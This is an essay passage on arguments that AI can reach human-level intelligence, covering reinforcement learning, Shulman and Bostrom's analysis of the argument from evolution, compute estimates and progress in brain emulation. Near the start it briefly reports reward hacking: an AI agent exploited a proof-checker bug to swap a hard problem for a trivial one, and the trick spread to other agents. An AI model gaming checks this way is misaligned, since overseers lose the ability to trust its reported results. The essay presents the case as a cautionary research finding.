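Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results instead of for matching examples, is now a major part of training language models. In one version, which Genewein and colleagues compare to AlphaZero, a model spends extra computation on a problem, developers keep the better answers, and the next model trains on them. The selection is essential because models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse.

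There is evidence that models can produce results that no human example contained. Besides the fluid-flow proof, the report mentions faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proposed, computer-checkable proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. It does not separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer searches and human direction. The results also come from areas where, as in Go, a computer can check much of the work.

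Reinforcement learning can teach a model a new skill by raising its chance of success, if that chance starts out small enough. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, although its random starting network could in principle have played a perfect game by luck. A sceptic might say that such training only brings out answers a model could already have given. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 10,000, so raising its success rate to one in two makes it far more reliable but arguably doesn't teach it anything new. That objection applies equally to AlphaGo Zero, so it would also imply that going from random moves to superhuman play involved learning nothing new.

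Scoring is the more serious problem. Even in mathematics, a reward can go wrong in ways that the result of a Go game cannot. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Good automatic checks are much rarer outside mathematics and programming.

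New proofs and algorithms show that language models can go beyond the answers in their training data, but they are weaker evidence about the Abstraction Barrier, because a new proof can use only existing concepts. Stronger evidence would be a model that worked from raw measurements, proposed a quantity as basic as force, and used it to make predictions that experiments confirmed. Genewein and colleagues list no achievement of that kind.

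## The argument from evolution and Shulman and Bostrom's test of it

The argument from evolution is that natural selection produced human intelligence without any examples to imitate, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) found that the obvious version of this argument has a gap that other facts about evolution only partly fill.

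### The argument and its premises

In 1976 Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Intelligent animals likewise show that intelligence is possible, and Moravec thought this should give people "great confidence" that they would soon build it.

The first premise of Chalmers's version is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. He argues separately for the steps beyond the human level.

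Most of the work is in the second premise, and Shulman and Bostrom give two ways of spelling it out. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

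The other is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which make many slightly different versions of a program, test them, keep the best and repeat the process. The argument keeps the first two premises and adds that people will soon have computers fast enough to reproduce, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. The engineers would need very little insight but a great deal of computing power.

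The first premise is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom grant the fourth. A sceptic might not grant the fourth, because a moderately difficult problem can still take centuries to solve, but that objection affects when someone might succeed more than whether anyone can.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it depends on confidence in engineers, which has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Anyone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the argument from evolution. Flight is also a favourable example, because aircraft now fly faster than any bird. No engineer has built a machine that, like a cow, turns grass into energy, heals its own wounds and produces more of itself. People who disagree about the third premise in effect disagree about whether intelligence is more like flight or more like these abilities that engineers haven't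 reproduced together.

### Why every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

The gap is in the second premise. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which develops on most planets with life. In the other, human-level intelligence takes so much luck that it develops on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. In both cases, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that intelligence evolved there, because planets where it didn't evolve have no civilisations.

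This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain observers could be there to collect the evidence. Someone who interviewed only lottery winners and concluded that most tickets win would be making a similar mistake.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

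Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Before you learn your room number, Self-Sampling gives even odds, while Self-Indication gives odds of 100 to 1 for tails, because tails means 100 times as many people. Suppose you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so Self-Sampling now gives odds of 100 to 1 for heads, while Self-Indication gives even odds.

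The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose the universe has 10 billion planets with life, and you start out thinking it equally likely that intelligence arises on 1 in 10 of them or on 1 in 10 million. The higher rate would produce a billion civilisations and the lower rate a thousand. If civilisations are about the same size, Self-Indication favours the higher rate by a million to one. Self-Sampling, with intelligent beings as the reference class, leaves the odds even, because at either rate all of them would find that they had evolved.

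The odds are even only if the universe is large enough that observers are practically certain to exist under both hypotheses. With only 1,000 living planets, the second hypothesis would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing any civilisation. Self-Sampling would then favour the first by about 10,000 to 1, because under the second there would probably be no observers.

Self-Indication therefore gives the second premise enormous support, but hardly any of that support comes from evidence about biology. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if everything biologists knew made extremely hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable than easy evolution, a believer in Self-Indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was easy. The principle also implies that anyone who gives a non-zero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us should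 be certain of it. Some philosophers accept these results, but I would not want the case for AI to depend on them.

Self-Indication doesn't simply favour the easiest possible evolution either, because if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would appear as late as ours did or see an apparently empty galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that Self-Indication allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not almost impossibly rare.

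Anyone who rejects Self-Indication needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine, such as when intelligence evolved and whether other animals also became clever. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but these other facts could have been different.

### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence is rare. He saw no reason why the average time evolution needs to produce intelligent observers should be close to the lifetime of a star, so the average is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early in Earth's history, but humans appeared late. Carter concluded that the average time is probably much longer and that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck.

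He explained the luck by hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compared them to locks. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by guessing, and you hear only about the successful attempts. Even a lock that would take a million years to open on average took about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in those attempts, much like the other hard locks.

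In successful runs, the hard steps fall at random times across the available period, like points scattered along a line. If the period is T and there are *n* hard steps, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length. The expected time left after the last step is therefore:

T / (*n* + 1)

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion, so T is about 5.5 billion years. The chance of finishing *n* hard steps by a given time is proportional to the *n*th power of that time, so the share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did is (4.5/5.5)<sup>*n*</sup>.

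| Hard steps | Expected time left, in billions of years | Share finishing as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in a billion |

If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the best fit is four or five hard steps. Seven is quite possible, but a hundred is practically ruled out. The result depends heavily on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter thought life had about 10 billion years in total and settled on one or two steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites more recent estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years remaining. The upper figure would reduce the best fit to between two and three steps.

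The timing limits the number of hard steps but not how hard they were. A step that succeeds on one planet in a thousand and one that succeeds on one in 10<sup>1000</sup> would leave the same kind of record on the planets where they succeeded. So the model can't rule out that intelligence is extremely rare. It does suggest that most of the evolution of intelligence didn't require extraordinary luck.

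It also suggests that at most one hard step has occurred since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. If there were five hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the chance that any of the other four fell within the last 6 million of 4.5 billion years is about 1 in 190. An engineer who had built something with a chimpanzee's abilities would therefore face at most one more hard step, although one could be enough to stop the project.

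Mills and colleagues question whether any of the steps were hard. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average about 840 million years, roughly the even spacing the model predicts. But other origins may have died out without a trace, or the first success may have blocked later ones by taking over the available habitat.

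One of their examples is an amoeba called *Paulinella*, whose ancestors acquired photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago. The ancestors of plants had done the same thing more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated that as a unique event. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If the group had arisen and gone extinct in the distant past, nobody would know that the event happened twice.

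Mills and colleagues also explain why humans arrived late without assuming that human intelligence was improbable. Long-term human life needs at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which Earth reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of its history had passed. The lack of oxygen is a fairly obvious reason for a long delay, though Carter had written that it was hard to think of one.

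If they are right, the second premise becomes more plausible. Engineers don't have to wait for an atmosphere to change, so a delay caused by oxygen would not be evidence that intelligence is hard to engineer. However, Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative, not to have refuted Carter. The rise of oxygen might itself have depended on luck, in geology instead of biology. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a response to the paper, Hanson argues that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains most of the facts reasonably well. Telescopes may eventually help test the alternative, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets if the steps that produced ours were easy.

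### Crows, octopuses and the brain studies of 2025

In convergent evolution, similar traits evolve independently in different lineages. This is useful evidence here because humans could have evolved even if octopuses and crows had not become clever. If an ability evolved several times on one planet, it probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Its descendants evolved learning, memory and tool use in our lineage and in others. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

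Birds are independent evidence only if they didn't inherit the relevant brain circuits from an ancestor they share with mammals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute over whether they did. Birds have no neocortex, the six-layered outer part of a mammal's brain that handles reasoning. In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten found similar circuits in a different part of the bird brain, the dorsal ventricular ridge, and concluded that birds and mammals had both inherited them from their last common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later found that the neocortex and the dorsal ventricular ridge grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

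Studies published in February 2025 favoured separate evolution. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues) tracked when and where neurons formed in chick, mouse and gecko embryos. In all three animals, sensory information passes through neurons that receive it, others that combine it and others that send the result elsewhere. But in chicks and mice, these stages form in different orders and from different parts of the embryo. Their excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, also develop into different types.

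The inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were much more alike. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. A third study, also described by Quanta Magazine, found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that guides the development of these structures. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits independently, using partly shared components. Scientists still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth.

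These experiments show only that sensory circuits evolved separately in chickens and mice, which are not known for advanced reasoning. Concluding that intelligence evolved twice requires a further inference. This seems reasonable, since crows and chimpanzees use the same broad structures, but nobody has yet traced the circuits behind a crow's tool use in this way.

Shulman and Bostrom caution that the shared ancestor already had neurons, and perhaps some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that an early ancestor already had. They add that a crow's brain might be a dead end on the way to general intelligence, as Deep Blue was.

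The largest gap in this evidence is that no other lineage has independently reached the human level. This is less informative than it seems, because the first species to get there might prevent others from doing so. Humans are now the dominant tool users, and all other human species are extinct. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three readings of the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily from simple nervous systems, the last step from chimpanzee or crow to human may be hard, or our common ancestor may by luck have had a brain design that was easy to extend. Convergent evolution alone can't show which reading is right.

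### What it would cost to repeat evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having enough computing power to run them. Testing a candidate brain means running it, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, they would have 10<sup>24</sup> in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals.

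A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of the neuron's activity. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, everything has to run a billion times faster than in nature:

10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>3</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s

A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP. More detailed models of the neuron require far more computation.

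| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Realistic, with each neuron split into many parts | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

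Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10<sup>34</sup>. At 10<sup>31</sup>, each neuron would get only one operation every 17 minutes.

The correction helps their conclusion that even a century of progress at the usual rate, about tenfold every 6.7 years, would not close the gap from the fastest supercomputer of the time, which ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. A century at that rate would bring a gain of about 15 orders of magnitude, just about enough to reach 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP/s. Reaching 10<sup>34</sup> would take about 120 years.

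Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecast AI progress in a 2020 report, arrived at a lower total. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation, which multiplies 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s to get 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra based the rate on about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors being alive at any time, each with as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm, which works out at 10,000 FLOP/s per animal. Her total is about 3,000 times lower than the 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP above because she assumed a rate 1,000 times lower and about a third of the time. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses a thermodynamic argument to suggest an upper bound of 1.79 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP.

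The largest published estimate of the compute used to train an AI model is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. At the rate of progress that Shulman and Bostrom used, closing this gap with faster hardware alone would take about 96 years.

These totals could be far too high, because natural selection was a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Intelligence also uses energy and slows growth, so evolution often selected against it. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows whether that would lower the totals by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

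The totals could also be too low, because they cover only the brains. Sempere objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so anyone repeating evolution would also have to simulate the environment. On Cotra's figures, simulating each animal's surroundings would double the total if it took just 10,000 FLOP/s, and a detailed physical world would take much more. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* replied that the animals might instead play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would be more efficient than a copy of nature. Such an environment would still have to be rich enough, however. AlphaGo Zero trained on Go, which takes very little compute to simulate, and learned only to play Go.

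These estimates all assume that Earth was a typical planet. If intelligence arises on only one in 10 million planets with life, someone might have to repeat the whole process about 10 million times, which would raise Cotra's total to 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP. The second premise therefore matters to this argument too, and having more computing power doesn't remove the need for it.

### What today's systems change

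Developers built today's leading AI systems with gradient descent rather than by repeating evolution. Gradient descent gets far more information from each test. An animal's success or failure at reproducing gives little information about which of its genes helped, while gradient descent finds a separate correction for every number in the network. These systems reached their present abilities with less than a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's total, so machine intelligence clearly doesn't always require as much computation as evolution did.

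That makes the argument from evolutionary algorithms much less important. If engineers have a method that needs less computing power, it hardly matters whether they could get enough to simulate evolution. The argument from problem difficulty gains some direct support, because its third premise was about what engineers could do, and they have now done a good deal of it.

Language models, however, learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced, so their training doesn't start from the same place as natural selection. Comparing a training run with the whole of evolution is a little like comparing the effort of photocopying a book with the effort of writing it, though models can solve some problems that no text had answered. The relatively small amount of computation used to train them is therefore poor evidence that evolution's task was easy. And because their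 abilities are still uneven, we can't conclude from them that this method will lead to AGI.

### From ape to human

Some writers draw a second lesson from evolution. Chimpanzees and people separated only about 6 million years ago, or 300,000 generations at 20 years each. A person's brain has the same general layout as a chimpanzee's, which weighs about 400 grams, but is roughly three times as heavy. Yet only people have built cities and spacecraft. These writers argue that if such a small change in the brain brought such a large gain, a modest improvement in a machine might do the same.

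There is decent evidence that the change was small. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study which found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. Other animals also use tools, solve problems and pass on learned behaviour, though to a lesser degree. If the hard-steps model is right, there could have been one improbable transition after the split, but two are unlikely.

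The philosopher Magnus Vinding disputes the size of the gain, arguing that accumulated culture explains much of the difference between what people and chimpanzees can do. Building a spacecraft or a Boeing 747, for example, depends on knowledge that earlier generations left behind.

History supports him. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and spaceflight less than 70. Human brains have changed too little since farming began to explain the progress from ploughs to rockets. The lesson rests on comparing a chimpanzee with a modern engineer, but it would be fairer to compare the chimpanzee with a person who grew up without language, teaching or tools. That person would probably still be cleverer, but by a much smaller margin.

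Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn algebra or hold ordinary conversations. Some difference in the brain must allow people to absorb culture.

A toy calculation shows how a small difference of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total eventually settles at 2 units if that share is 50%, 10 units if it is 90%, and 100 units if it is 99%. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies what the group knows by ten, although nobody has become any better at discovering things.

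On this account, a small change in the brain brought an enormous gain, but mostly by making people better at learning from one another. That weakens the analogy with machines, because a language model already learns from a large part of what people have written and so has received much of the benefit that culture gave to humans. The next small improvement in its design need not bring a comparable jump. But software can pass on what it has learned by exact copying, which no human teacher can do. If machines became good at discovering new things, their knowledge could accumulate with far less of it lost as it is passed on than ours.

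## Attempts to copy a brain, from the worm to the mouse

Repeating evolution would take an enormous amount of computation, but engineers could instead try to copy its result. A computer model that worked just as a human brain does would have human-level intelligence, even if its makers had no theory of intelligence.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers states this argument in three premises: the human brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and an emulation of it would be an AI.

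Calling the brain a machine means that it is a physical system whose parts follow physical laws. As far as anyone knows, a computer with enough data and time can calculate the behaviour of such a system as closely as necessary. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, because he thinks the mind is not computable. An emulation wouldn't have to predict a particular person's future thoughts. Its small errors may grow, as they do in weather forecasts, and soon make it behave differently from the brain it copied. But the original brain would also have behaved differently if a few of its molecules had moved differently, and the person would have been just as intelligent.

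John Searle objected that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer Chinese messages. The answers convince native speakers, but the person understands neither the messages nor the answers. Critics suggested a program that copied the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. Searle then replaced the rule book with water pipes, whose valves the person opens and closes in the same pattern as the neurons fire. He argued that there would still be no understanding.

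In both versions the answers are good, so neither challenges the claim that a machine could perform as well as a person. Searle also liked to point out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, but a simulated chess player's moves are real moves, and a simulated mathematician's proof would be a real proof.

The argument shows at most that a brain can be copied in principle. To make a copy in practice, someone has to find out what to put into it. If researchers had complete data on a small brain and an accurate model of it still failed, that would be evidence against the principle, but nobody has had such data.

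### What a copy requires

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

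Building an emulation requires a connectome, recordings of activity, and a model that combines them. To make a connectome, researchers cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. To record activity, which requires a living brain, researchers either insert electrodes or give the neurons a fluorescent protein that lights up when they are active.

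The model is a set of equations for the neurons, with adjustable numbers for properties such as the strength of each connection. Researchers adjust these numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. Many different settings often fit. For example, if a neuron's output is 10 whenever its two inputs are both active, the inputs might contribute 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or 12 and -2. Only an experiment that activates the inputs separately can show which is correct.

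*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website where Zanichelli and colleagues summarise their report, sets a minimum standard for an emulation, though a model that meets it can still be inaccurate. The model must cover almost all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome and include different cell types. It must also represent each neuron as at least a single point that adds up its inputs, and run on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send.

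The table shows how far researchers have got with five animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What the models cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All, in several individuals | About half | Crawling towards food |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% | Some eye movements and swimming |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Upper third of the brain | Feeding, grooming, motion vision |
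| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1.4% | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% | Tiny areas, in patients | Every neuron, with guessed wiring |

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Recording has improved too, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than a shortage of computing power.

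### Forty years with a map of the worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long. Its first connectome appeared in 1986, after 15 years of work. The team's computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. Nobody has since built a model that does everything a worm does. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that critics of brain emulation often raise this failure. A lack of computing power can't explain it, because an ordinary home computer can run a model of the worm.

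The main reason is that a wiring map omits much of what determines how a nervous system behaves. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to its inputs. OpenWorm, a project that volunteers and scientists started in 2011, had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let electric current through a neuron's membrane, so it had to estimate the rest from other species.

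Neurons also send signals that don't follow the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on neurons with no direct connection to the sender. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated individual neurons with light while recording the others. They measured 23,433 pairs, and the signals often took routes the connectome didn't predict. No model of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

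Researchers can't easily fill these gaps by watching a living worm. As it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, which makes individual neurons hard to follow. Combining data from several worms introduces errors, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. The neurons respond to what the body senses, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food as real worms do. However, its makers had direct electrical measurements for only five of the neurons to check the model against.

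Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks predicted activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. The error fell by a factor of 1.57 each time the data doubled, so five doublings would reduce it about 9.5 times. The group estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Collecting them would take a lot of effort and money, but needing that much data doesn't suggest that copying a nervous system is impossible.

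### What the fruit fly's wiring predicted

The fruit fly is a better test of what wiring alone can do. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the wiring is similar from fly to fly and determines more of the brain's function than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more. The first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, has about 50 million synapses and took 33 person-years to proofread.

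Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model with very few additions. In the model, every neuron has the same electrical properties. If neuron A makes 20 excitatory synapses onto neuron C, each spike from A raises C's voltage by 20 units. If neuron B makes 5 inhibitory synapses onto C, each spike from B lowers C's voltage by 5 units. C's voltage leaks away over time, and C fires if the voltage reaches a threshold.

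They had to fit only one number, the size of the unit, and chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then activated or silenced particular neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Some experiments recorded neural activity, while others silenced neurons or switched them on with light to see how the fly behaved. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. The model also correctly predicted that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which is more impressive than reproducing known results.

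The tests mainly covered feeding and antenna-cleaning, which biologists had already studied closely. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and it has no learning, hormones or direct electrical connections between neurons. It still predicted a surprising amount from a wiring map and one fitted number.

Researchers built a separate model of the fly's visual system using the connectome's wiring, then set the strengths of the connections by training the model to detect motion. It reproduced several known properties of the real neurons, including which ones respond to movement in a particular direction. The model did much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition, so its performance depended on the connectome as well as the training.

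### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a start-up, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". According to Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

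Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model and the visual model to a virtual body that other researchers had published. Shiu works on the project, owns shares in the company, and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report.

The virtual fly runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. Simulated sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates how the activity spreads. The program then reads a few output neurons, which determine whether the fly turns, walks, cleans itself or eats. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

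The demonstration shows that a brain model based on a connectome can choose between a few behaviours in response to touch and taste. The trained controllers produce the walking, so the demonstration doesn't show that the copied brain can walk. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand, and used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain. Eon Systems admits that the visual input is somewhat "decorative", since it hardly affects what the fly does. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could have controlled the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

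The brain model leaves out most of what a fly does, yet it comes close to the minimum standard for an emulation. It covers about 127,400 of roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91%. The *State of Brain Emulation* report counts 90% of the neurons as a whole brain, but its website requires 95%. The model may also fall short on the variety of cells, because it gives every neuron the same electrical properties.

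Researchers at the University of Washington responded to the publicity with *The digital sphinx*. They connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body through a trainable network and rewarded the model for walking like a fly. It learned to walk, even though worms have no legs. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that a model works the way the animal's brain does.

Reviewers for the journal eLife accepted the warning but criticised the experiment. The team hadn't checked whether a randomly wired network would have done as well, and a worm's circuits can already produce rhythms, which are necessary for walking. The comparison with Eon's fly is also inexact, because Eon set the links between brain and body by hand instead of training them. A more direct test would be to shuffle the wiring of Eon's fly. If it still ate and cleaned itself at the right moments, the connectome would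 be irrelevant.

A newer connectome, from a male fly, includes the nerve cord, which fills one of these gaps. Mineault reviewed the many demonstrations that followed its release and found that most did not cover the whole path from sensing to movement. For example, a fly brain that played the video game Beat Saber had been trained on a single track and made little use of visual input.

### Mapping a mouse

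A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It had also recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons in the same animal, so researchers can compare a neuron's activity with its connections. Proofreading has covered only a small fraction of the neurons in the map. Models also cover only part of the mouse brain, and one of the larger ones simulates about 50,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex.

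According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping the whole brain could take 17 years. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

Schons thinks about five years and $100 million could now be enough to map a mouse connectome. One reason is PATHFINDER, software from Google Research that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That reduction would bring the proofreading cost in Wellcome's figures down to between $90 million and $260 million. Another reason is expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. These are projections, and in the same essay Schons also estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

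Recording is much further behind. Sampling 70 million neurons 200 times a second would require 14 billion readings per second. The largest recordings sample about a million neurons twice a second, which is 7,000 times fewer readings. Light doesn't penetrate far into brain tissue, and electrodes damage it, so better equipment may not be enough.

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That seems very unlikely, because an American government programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, but says it could take ten years longer and cost ten times as much.

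### From mouse to human

The largest detailed map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and people have fully proofread 104 of them.

Mapping a whole human brain for $1 billion would mean spending about one cent per neuron. The cost per neuron fell about 165-fold between the first worm connectome and the recent zebrafish projects, and it would have to fall another 10,000-fold to reach one cent. Human neurons are also larger and more complicated than a zebrafish's. Schons extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, assuming software does nearly all the proofreading.

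His optimistic estimate for a complete human emulation is lower, tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, presumably because he expects prices to keep falling. He adds that it could take another 20 to 50 years. This forecast depends on first successfully emulating a much smaller brain, which nobody has done.

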